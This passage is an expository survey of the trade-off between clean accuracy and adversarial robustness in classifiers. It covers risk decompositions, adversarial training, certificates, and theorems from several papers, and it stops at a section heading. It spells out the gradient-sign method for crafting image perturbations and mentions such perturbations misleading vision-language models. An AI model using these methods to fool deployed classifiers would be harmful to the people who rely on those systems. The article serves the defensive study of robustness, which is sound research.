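# The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness, and whether a tunable parameter can bound adversarial risk

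## Clean error, adversarial risk and what it means to control a bound

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Developers usually judge a classifier by how often it labels new inputs correctly. Adversarial robustness is a stricter standard that requires the label to stay correct even after an attacker makes a small, carefully chosen change to the input. Training a classifier to be more robust often makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

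In slides published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev lists accuracy and adversarial robustness as attributes that no AI system can maximise together, and concludes that organisations have to set priorities. Many training methods let the user do this by setting a numerical parameter, in the hope of gaining robustness by giving up some accuracy. It is easy to observe that changing this parameter changes test results, but much harder to prove that a given setting keeps the damage from every possible attack below some level.

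### An adversarial example

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that Google's image classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The new image still looks like a panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the pattern of changes, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

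To choose the pattern, they computed how the network's training loss (a score that is high when the network is wrong) would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. They then moved every pixel by the same small amount $r$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score $w^\top x$ to explain why such small steps do so much damage. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the score by $r\,m\,n$. No pixel changes by more than $r$, but the shift grows with the number of pixels because every change moves the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

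Twelve years later, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that small image changes still mislead leading vision-language models. Robust classifiers exist, but they are generally less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers on four benchmark tracks. On average, they trailed the best ordinary model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the track. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker network designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

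### Splitting adversarial risk into two parts

In this section, $X$ is a random input, $Y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier. The attack radius $r$ is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius means little without its norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change within the maximum-norm radius can have a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean radius.

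Four probabilities describe how a classifier fares. In each of them, "some $x'$" means some input within distance $r$ of $X$.

- Clean error, $C(f)$: the probability that $f(X)\neq Y$. Clean accuracy is one minus this.
- Adversarial risk, $A_r(f)$: the probability that some $x'$ has $f(x')\neq Y$.
- Boundary error, $B_r(f)$: the probability that $f(X)=Y$ but some $x'$ has $f(x')\neq f(X)$.
- Boundary volume, $V_r(f)$: the probability that some $x'$ has $f(x')\neq f(X)$, whether or not $f(X)$ is correct.

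Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact identity:

$$A_r(f) = C(f) + B_r(f).$$

The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so every input that $f$ already mislabels counts towards adversarial risk, and these inputs contribute $C(f)$. Any other input that counts towards it must have $f(X)=Y$ and some $x'$ with $f(x')\neq Y$. Because $f(X)=Y$, the second condition is equivalent to $f(x')\neq f(X)$, so these inputs contribute the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so adversarial risk is the sum of the two contributions.

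Boundary volume drops the condition $f(X)=Y$, so it is at least as large as boundary error, and therefore

$$A_r(f) \le C(f) + V_r(f).$$

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses this bound and makes small boundary volume a target for learning. The bound is loose because it counts inputs that are both mislabelled and close to a boundary twice. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of inputs, 8% of inputs lie within $r$ of a different prediction, and 2% are in both groups. The adversarial risk is 16%, and the bound gives 18%. The bound is never more than twice the adversarial risk, because the adversarial risk is at least as large as each of the two terms.

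Boundary volume does not depend on the correct labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to study it. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), which calls it "boundary susceptibility probability", proves a sharper version of the factor of two. The result uses excess risk, which is a classifier's risk minus the clean error of the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible clean error for the given data. For every two-label classifier and every distribution, adversarial excess risk is at least half the sum of clean excess risk and boundary volume, and at most the full sum. This version is more informative when the labels are noisy, because a large unavoidable error would otherwise dominate both bounds.

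### A striped example

Zhang, Xing and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much clean error and adversarial risk can differ. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which they divide into an even number of stripes of width $r$. The correct label alternates between negative and positive from stripe to stripe, starting with negative. The attacker can move an input by up to $r$.

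The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its clean error is 0. But every input (apart from isolated points) lies within $r$ of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can always flip the prediction, and the boundary error and adversarial risk are both 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can change its prediction, so its clean error and adversarial risk are both 1/2.

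No classifier has lower adversarial risk than that. We can pair each input $x$ in a negative stripe with $x+r$ in the positive stripe to its right. If the classifier gives both the same label, it misclassifies one of them. If it labels both correctly, the attacker can move either one onto the other and get the wrong answer. If it labels both incorrectly, both are errors without an attack. In every case, at least one input in the pair counts toward adversarial risk, so the risk is at least one half.

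A classifier between the two extremes can follow the stripes on a fraction $p$ of the interval, ending after a positive stripe, and label the rest positive. Its clean error is $(1-p)/2$ and its adversarial risk is $(1+p)/2$. These sum to 1, so lowering clean error raises adversarial risk by the same amount. In this example, varying the penalty weight in the training objective of Zhang, Xing and colleagues also moves between these extremes. The resulting classifier tends to the Bayes classifier as the weight on robustness approaches zero, and to the constant classifier as the weight grows without limit.

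One objection to the example is that when the attacker moves an input into the next stripe, the correct label changes too, so the "wrong" answer is right for the altered input. Adversarial risk holds the label fixed at $Y$ regardless. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) assumes that $r$ is small enough for the true label to stay the same, as it does for the panda. The example therefore depends heavily on the width of the stripes. If the stripes have a larger width $w$, only inputs within $r$ of an edge are vulnerable, a fraction of about $2r/w$. Answering wrongly on a whole stripe to remove its two edges adds $w$ of clean error and saves at most $4r$ of boundary error. Once $w$ exceeds $4r$, doing so increases adversarial risk, and the Bayes classifier minimises both clean error and adversarial risk.

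### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training cannot minimise a count of mistakes directly, because the count moves in jumps and gives no slope to follow. Developers minimise a surrogate loss instead, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure:

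$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta, X+\delta, Y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the change to the input and $L$ for the surrogate loss. Min-max adversarial training alternates between an inner search and an outer update. For each batch of training inputs, the inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the allowed change that raises the loss most. PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and, whenever a step leaves the allowed region, moves back to the nearest point inside it. The outer update then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered inputs. If the inner search always found the true maximum, a small training loss would rule out nearly every successful attack on the training inputs, but PGD is not guaranteed to find that maximum for a deep network.

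### Attacks bound the risk from below, proofs from above

If an attack finds a changed input within radius $r$ that the classifier mislabels, the classifier is not robust at the original input. If the attack finds nothing, either no such change exists or the search missed it. The share of test inputs that an attack breaks is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial risk over the test set, and attacked accuracy, the share still classified correctly, is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

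Uesato and colleagues found that the overstatement can be very large. They attacked several published defences with a gradient-free search, which estimates slopes from the classifier's outputs at pairs of nearby points. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans CIFAR-10 images before classifying them, and from 75% to zero for a denoising defence on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These defences had mostly made harmful changes harder to find. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues ended just below its original 47%, which is good evidence of its robustness but not a proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted their own search from 100,000 random points on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, but they grant that isolated worse points could exist.

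The same caution applies to the best current results. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its clean error on the test images is therefore 6.4%. Its adversarial risk on those images is at least 24.72% and its boundary error is at least 18.32%, but these figures give no upper bound on either.

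An upper bound on adversarial risk needs an argument that covers every allowed change to the input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a certificate as a proof that $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for all $\delta$ up to a given size. Linear classifiers have an exact certificate. If $f$ predicts the sign of $w^\top x+b$, the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_2$, and no smaller change can alter the label. For the maximum norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. An exact calculation is rarely practical for deep networks, so their certificates tend to prove a smaller safe radius than the true one.

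Certificates for single inputs still have to become a statement about adversarial risk. Take $n$ new test inputs and let $q$ be the share that the classifier either mislabels or cannot certify at radius $r$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$A_r(f) \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test inputs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra term is about 1.5 percentage points. Certified accuracy, $1-q$, holds against any attacker within the stated norm and radius, whereas attacked accuracy measures performance only against the attacks that someone tried, as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses. True accuracy under the worst attack lies between these two figures, which can be far apart.

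### Parameters and three kinds of control

Users can set quite different things.

- The training radius is the size of the changes that adversarial training searches over. It need not equal the radius $r$ of the later attack.
- The penalty weight decides how heavily training punishes predictions that vary near a training input.
- The transport penalty is the price that training puts on moving data points. A high price permits little movement.
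- The bandwidth is the width of the neighbourhood from which a method pools labels to make a prediction. Zhang, Peng and Yang widen it as $r$ grows.
- The noise level is the spread of the random noise that a method adds to an input before taking a majority vote over predictions.
- The mixing weight sets the share of a robust classifier in a blend with an ordinary one. Such a blend, MixedNUTS, has the smallest accuracy gap to the best ordinary model on Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 track.
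- The Lipschitz limit caps how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes.

Lower values of the transport penalty and the Lipschitz limit are meant to give more robustness. Authors describe nearly all of these parameters as controlling the trade-off, but they use "controlling" for claims of very different strength.

The weakest kind of control is directional, meaning that moving the parameter one way tends to lower measured adversarial risk. The evidence comes from attacking trained models, so it has all the weaknesses of attacks. A setting that only made harmful changes harder for the attack to find would produce the same drop in measured risk.

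Certified control means that the user can compute a valid upper bound on adversarial risk after training, usually with a stated confidence, and that the parameter influences the bound's value. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), for instance, derives upper and lower bounds from the training data. A parameter can change such a bound without changing the risk. Two networks might both have a true adversarial risk of 30%, with a proven upper bound of 60% for one and 35% for the other, only because the second is easier to analyse. The user of the second network knows more about its risk, but an attacker would do equally well against either. The size of the bound matters as much as the proof, since a bound of 100% is valid for any network but useless.

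The strongest kind of control is control in advance, where the choice of parameter fixes a bound, or a stated part of one, before training begins. That part is often boundary volume, and the user has to measure clean error afterwards. A guarantee on boundary volume alone is easy to meet, because a constant classifier has zero boundary volume at every radius, even though it is wrong half the time in the striped example.

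## Theorems that robustness must cost accuracy

In the striped example, no classifier has both low clean error and low adversarial risk, but only because the stripes are no wider than the attack. Several theorems prove that robustness also requires giving up some accuracy on less contrived data, under assumptions about either the distribution of inputs and labels or the class of predictors. Many of these losses remain even with unlimited data and computing power. Showing that photographs or text have the assumed distribution takes separate evidence.

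### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-label problem in which the most accurate classifiers rely on information that an attacker can reverse. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

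Suppose $d$ is 10,000, $\eta$ is 0.03 and $p$ is 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $r = 2\eta$, which is 0.06 here, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, giving it the distribution it would have under the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy then drops from above 99% to below 1%. The strong feature is always near $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

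The theorem covers every classifier, however complicated. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then accuracy against an attacker with $r \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

(Here $\delta$ is an allowance for clean error, not a change to the input.)

The proof compares conflicts, where the strong feature shows one label and the weak features have the distribution of the other, with agreements, where both match the same label. Let $u$ be the probability that the classifier predicts the strong feature's label in a conflict, and $v$ the probability that it predicts the opposite label in an agreement. Without an attack, the weak features always have the true label's distribution, so both predictions are errors. Conflicts occur with probability $1-p$, so the clean error is $(1-p)u + pv$.

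The attack reverses the weak features. Conflicts now occur with probability $p$, and the two responses that used to be errors are the only correct ones. Accuracy under this attack is therefore $pu + (1-p)v$. Because $p$ is at least one half,

$$pu + (1-p)v \;\le\; pu + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,v \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)u + pv\big],$$

and the bracket is the clean error.

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19% and its adversarial risk is at least 81%. The ceiling on robust accuracy is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% ceiling for any $r$ below 1. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the ceiling by 76 points. The 19% ceiling is also nearly attainable, because a classifier that uses the strong feature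 on a random fifth of inputs and the average on the rest has about 99% clean accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed how a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, learns this problem when $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training at radius $2\eta$ or more puts zero weight on every weak feature, and both accuracies become $p$.

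One objection is that accuracy and robustness cannot conflict in real images, because people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, trained models may depend on such features and would lose accuracy without them.

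Their evidence that real data resemble the construction comes from a small test in which they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate very weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Beyond a certain number, adding pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This supports the mechanism for linear classifiers on one easy task, but it may not extend to deep networks, which can compute features from combinations of pixels.

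### The exact curve for linear regression

In linear regression, the whole trade-off curve can be written down. The output is now a number rather than a label, so the two quantities to compare are the average squared error on unaltered inputs, $R(\theta)$, and the average squared error under attack, $R_r(\theta)$. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and that the output is $\theta_0^\top x$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a predictor $\theta^\top x$ and an attacker with Euclidean radius $r$,

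$$R(\theta) = \sigma^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

$$R_r(\theta) = R(\theta) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; r\,\|\theta\|\sqrt{R(\theta)} + r^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The second formula follows from the first. The attacker shifts the prediction away from the truth by the maximum possible amount, $r\|\theta\|$, so an error of size $|e|$ becomes $|e| + r\|\theta\|$. Squaring this and averaging over a normally distributed error gives the three terms.

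Larger coefficients let the attacker change the prediction more, so the robust predictor shrinks them. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every point on the best possible trade-off curve comes from multiplying the true coefficients $\theta_0$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on how much weight the user gives to clean error relative to error under attack. When $\|\theta_0\|$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and $r$ is 0.5, the true coefficients have a squared error of 1 on clean data and about 2.05 under attack. The predictor with the lowest error under attack shrinks the coefficients to about 52% of their true size, which raises the clean error to about 1.23 and lowers the error under attack to about 1.76.

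More data cannot remove this trade-off, because the curve already assumes that the user knows $\theta_0$. Limited data can hide it, though. Javanmard and colleagues show that adversarial training raises clean error when data is plentiful but lowers it when there are fewer training examples than coefficients, because shrinking the coefficients also reduces overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in neural networks, most clearly on MNIST.

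Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, studied smooth losses with a single best model. They found that when the attack radius $r$ is small, full adversarial training increases the clean loss by an amount that grows with $r^2$, so halving the radius cuts the increase to about a quarter.

### Gaussian classes and the rare class

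For classification, the simplest model with an exact answer has two classes with normally distributed inputs. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, place the class means at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with variance 1 in every direction. A share $s$ of inputs is positive. With $q = \ln\frac{1-s}{s}$, the Bayes classifier predicts "positive" when

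$$x^\top\mu > \frac{q}{2}.$$

Against a Euclidean attacker with $r < \|\mu\|$, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk predicts "positive" when

$$x^\top\mu > \frac{q}{2\,(1-r/\|\mu\|)}.$$

The attacker's best move is to push each input straight towards the other class. For a linear classifier, this has the same effect as moving both class means closer to the origin by $r$. The lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore the clean error of the Bayes classifier for the classes with these shifted means. To show that no curved boundary does better, Dobriban and colleagues use the theorem that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by $r$ in every direction.

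If the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and the Bayes classifier is also the most robust classifier, so there is no trade-off. Attacks still raise its error, from a clean error of 15.9% to an adversarial risk of 30.9% when $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, but no other classifier improves on either figure.

If the classes are unequal, the robust threshold moves towards the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with $\|\mu\| = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and a positive class that makes up 20% of inputs. Their formulas give these values:

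| Classifier | Clean error | Clean error on the rare class | Clean error on the common class | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 11.2% | 37.9% | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Most robust classifier | 13.7% | 65.0% | 0.9% | 18.6% |

The robust classifier's overall clean accuracy is 2.5 percentage points lower, and the loss comes entirely from the rare class. It misses almost two thirds of rare inputs, while its error on the common class goes down. Someone screening for a rare disease or fraud could find that unacceptable, and would not see it from the overall clean error. The Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is also slightly worse than the 20% from always predicting the common class.

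Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, some threshold on $x^\top\mu$ does at least as well on both clean error and adversarial risk. The threshold is a parameter that gives complete control over both in advance, because a formula determines their values at each setting. This control requires knowing the data distribution, which a developer working with photographs does not know.

Adding a third class makes the best classifier change less smoothly as the problem changes. With normally distributed classes centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class. A small change in the problem can switch the best classifier from one form to another, so its predictions may change abruptly even when a parameter changes gradually.

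### Unequal variances and adversarially trained transformers

In this model, equally common classes avoid the trade-off only because the inputs vary equally in every direction. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, 2019) allow unequal variances and find that the best classifier then depends on the attack radius, even when the classes are equally common. They trace this to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the data.

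For a Euclidean attacker and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$ with

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero when $r$ is zero and grows with $r$. Without an attacker, the classifier puts a large weight on any direction with little variance, even if the class means barely differ there. A small attack in that direction then does great damage. Raising $\tau$ reduces those weights.

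Suppose a classifier predicts the label $y$ from two features. The first has mean $2y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.2y$ and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, but an attacker with $r = 0.25$ can reverse the sign of the second's mean. The Bayes classifier has a clean error of 0.23% and an adversarial risk of 14.6%. The most robust classifier has a clean error of 1.4% and an adversarial risk of 3.3%, a trade-off most users would probably accept.

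*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends this analysis to a simplified transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The network learns in context, meaning that it receives labelled examples of a new task along with an input to classify, and its parameters stay fixed. Every task has two balanced normal classes and uses the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, rotated at random. The attacker alters only the input to be classified.

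The theorem on accuracy assumes unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples per task. It also requires that $r$ is smaller than $\|\mu\|$ and that the network has enough layers. Let $k$ be the number of distinct variances among the principal directions in which the class means differ. After adversarial training, the transformer's clean error exceeds that of the Bayes classifier by

- zero, if $r = 0$ or $k = 1$;
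- a positive constant, the same for every task, if $r > 0$ and $k \ge 2$.

With $k = 1$, adding $\tau$ changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, so no prediction changes. With two or more variances, $w$ turns away from the Bayes direction. The constant depends on $r$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and can be very small. In the two-feature example, the constant is about 1.2 percentage points.

Poor training does not explain this loss, because Kumano proves that the adversarially trained transformer approaches the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have on each task. Ordinary training provably falls short of that minimum whenever $r > 0$ and $k \ge 2$. The proofs cover only normally distributed classes with a shared mean and covariance. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy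 from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, and accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The results match the direction the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not predict the size of either loss.

### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, warns against generalising from such models, because most of them have a simple, nearly linear best predictor. Bahmani's own result, which assumes very little about the data, formalises the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

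Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor on unaltered inputs and $R_r(f)$ its average loss under attack. The loss is either half the squared error or, for classification, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard surrogate loss. The mean local sharpness of $f$ measures how far its output can move within the attack radius:

$$L_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\|f(x')-f(X)\|_1^2\Big].$$

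Let $Y'$ be a second label drawn independently for the same input $X$. Then for every predictor,

$$R(f) + R_r(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac16\max\big\{L_r(f),\; \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|_1^2\big\}.$$

The sharpness term comes from a version of the triangle inequality. If a small change in the input changes the output a lot, the output cannot be close to the same label both before and after the change. The other term reflects noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. Since loss under attack is never below clean loss, $R_r(f)$ must be at least $L_r(f)/12$.

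The inequality shows that sharp predictors are vulnerable. It implies a trade-off only if every predictor with nearly optimal clean loss is sharp, which has to be checked for the data and class of predictors at hand. For the plain count of mistakes, Bahmani's version implies that clean error plus adversarial risk is at least the boundary volume. This is weaker than the previous section's result that adversarial risk alone is at least the boundary volume.

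Bahmani works through an example in which the condition can be checked. The target is $(\theta_\star^\top x)^m$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictors are all functions of the form $(\theta^\top x)^m$. Let the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}$ be the average squared target divided by $\sigma^2$. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that the attacker has a Euclidean limit. Accurate prediction under attack is then impossible once $r$ is much larger than

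$$\min\Big\{\frac{K^m}{m}\,\mathrm{SNR}^{-1/2},\; K\,\mathrm{SNR}^{-1/(2m)}\Big\},$$

unless the signal-to-noise ratio is low. The constant $K$ depends on $m$ and on how heavy the tails of the data are. In the linear case, $m$ and $K$ are both 1 and the threshold is $\sigma/\|\theta_\star\|$. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, that is 0.1, up to a constant factor. A stronger signal lowers the threshold because the best clean loss is smaller, so the same attack does more damage relative to it.

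Two of Bahmani's remarks about this example need correcting. Bahmani says in the introduction that robustness deteriorates as the degree $m$ rises, but for light-tailed data at a fixed, high signal-to-noise ratio, the derived threshold rises with $m$. For attackers limited in the maximum norm, Bahmani also gives a threshold smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In the linear case, this factor is right when the target's weight is spread evenly over the inputs. If the target depends on a single input, the attacker can shift the prediction only through that input, and the factor disappears.

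Another theorem in the same paper gives a necessary condition for robustness. An accurate predictor has to vary across the data about as much as the labels do. If every predictor in the class that varies this much also varies a lot within the attack radius, near-ideal robustness is impossible. Data in two well-separated clusters can avoid this problem, since a predictor can be flat on each cluster and change only in the gap between them.

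### A floor under every classifier

Another group of theorems gives lower bounds on the adversarial risk of any classifier, without considering clean error. The pairing argument from the striped example works for any two classes. Bhagoji and colleagues pair inputs with different labels that the attacker can move to the same point, which under a norm limit means inputs within distance $2r$ of each other. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

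To get the strongest lower bound from this argument, we find as many such pairs as possible without using any input twice. Suppose a data set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and we can form at most 30 cat–dog pairs within $2r$ this way. Every classifier then fails on at least 30 of the 200 images, so adversarial risk on this data set is at least 15%.

For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes a problem in optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another at the least cost. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its members coincide and 1 otherwise. Let $T_r$ be the lowest average cost of matching the two classes. When the classes are equally common, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

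$$\min_f A_r(f) = \tfrac12\,(1-T_r).$$

This is an exact minimum, so some classifier attains it. For the stripes, $T_r$ is zero and the floor is one half, as before.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives explicit lower bounds on adversarial error from the geometry of the classes. Unlike earlier results, these bounds do not rely on the classifier making some errors on clean inputs, so they can apply even where perfect clean accuracy is possible.

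With more than two labels, it is necessary to consider larger groups of points as well as pairs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) builds on an earlier formulation that assigns each data point the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack. If the attacker can move a group of points with different labels to the same place, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The best achievable robust accuracy is the largest average probability possible under these constraints.

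Suppose that the data set is three images with three different labels, and that all three can reach a common point. Their numbers add up to at most 1, so the average is at most one third and adversarial risk is at least two thirds. If we check only pairs, each image can have the number one half, and the lower bound on risk drops to one half. This bound is still valid and takes less computation. The 2025 paper extends the method to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training. For cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same, but the average of the numbers' logarithms replaces the average of the numbers.

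No penalty weight, training radius or noise level can reduce adversarial risk below such a floor for the stated data, norm and radius. But a positive floor does not imply a trade-off. The balanced normal classes with equal variances have a floor of 30.9% at $r = 0.5$, and the Bayes classifier achieves it.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed floors on adversarial risk for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, and compared them with the best robust networks of 2019. The gap between the networks and the floor widened as the attack radius grew, and was largest on CIFAR-10. A floor computed from a sample of images is on average no higher than the floor for the full distribution, so these figures may understate the true limit. Even so, overlap between the classes in the sampled images does not account for the adversarial risk of those CIFAR-10 networks.

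## Theorems that the cost can be small or absent

Some adversarial risk is unavoidable only if an attacker can move inputs with different labels to the same point. If the classes are too far apart for that, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that standard image datasets have classes this far apart, and that the accuracy lost in practice comes from current training methods rather than robustness itself.

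### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier measures the distance $D_i(x)$ from an input $x$ to the nearest possible member of each class $i$, and predicts the nearest class. If $x$ belongs to class $y$, then $D_y(x)=0$ and $D_j(x)\ge 2r$ for every other class $j$. Moving $x$ by up to $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so afterwards

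$$D_y(x') \le r \le D_j(x').$$

Class $y$ is still the nearest, and no tie is possible if the classes are more than $2r$ apart. The scores $D_i(x)/r$ are also locally Lipschitz, meaning that near the data they change by at most a fixed multiple (here $1/r$) of the distance moved. The decision boundary can be as complicated as the data require, as long as it runs through the gaps between classes.

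Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps in four image datasets, using the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius $r$ |
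|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance exceeds $2r$, although for SVHN this is true only after removing three of its 73,257 training images, which are mislabelled duplicates or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

These distances were measured in finite samples. Adding examples can shrink the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, so the full classes might still touch. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such close pairs must be rare, because the test sets contain almost none.

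A more serious objection is that a robust classifier may exist without being learnable. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible member of each class. With only a training set, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the label of the closest training image. This classifier resists attacks of size $r$ on an image if the closest training image of the same class is nearer than any training image of another class by more than $2r$. The table shows that images are far from other classes, but a new photograph may be just as far from every training image of its own class.

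Yang and colleagues' networks show the same problem. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 44% on the test images. The network could fit the training set robustly, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new images. Clean test accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem somewhat. When added to TRADES, the penalty-based method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, at the highest penalty weight tested, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged at 84.7%. That is still nine points below ordinary training, and the attack was fairly weak, with ten steps.

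### Classifiers that are too simple

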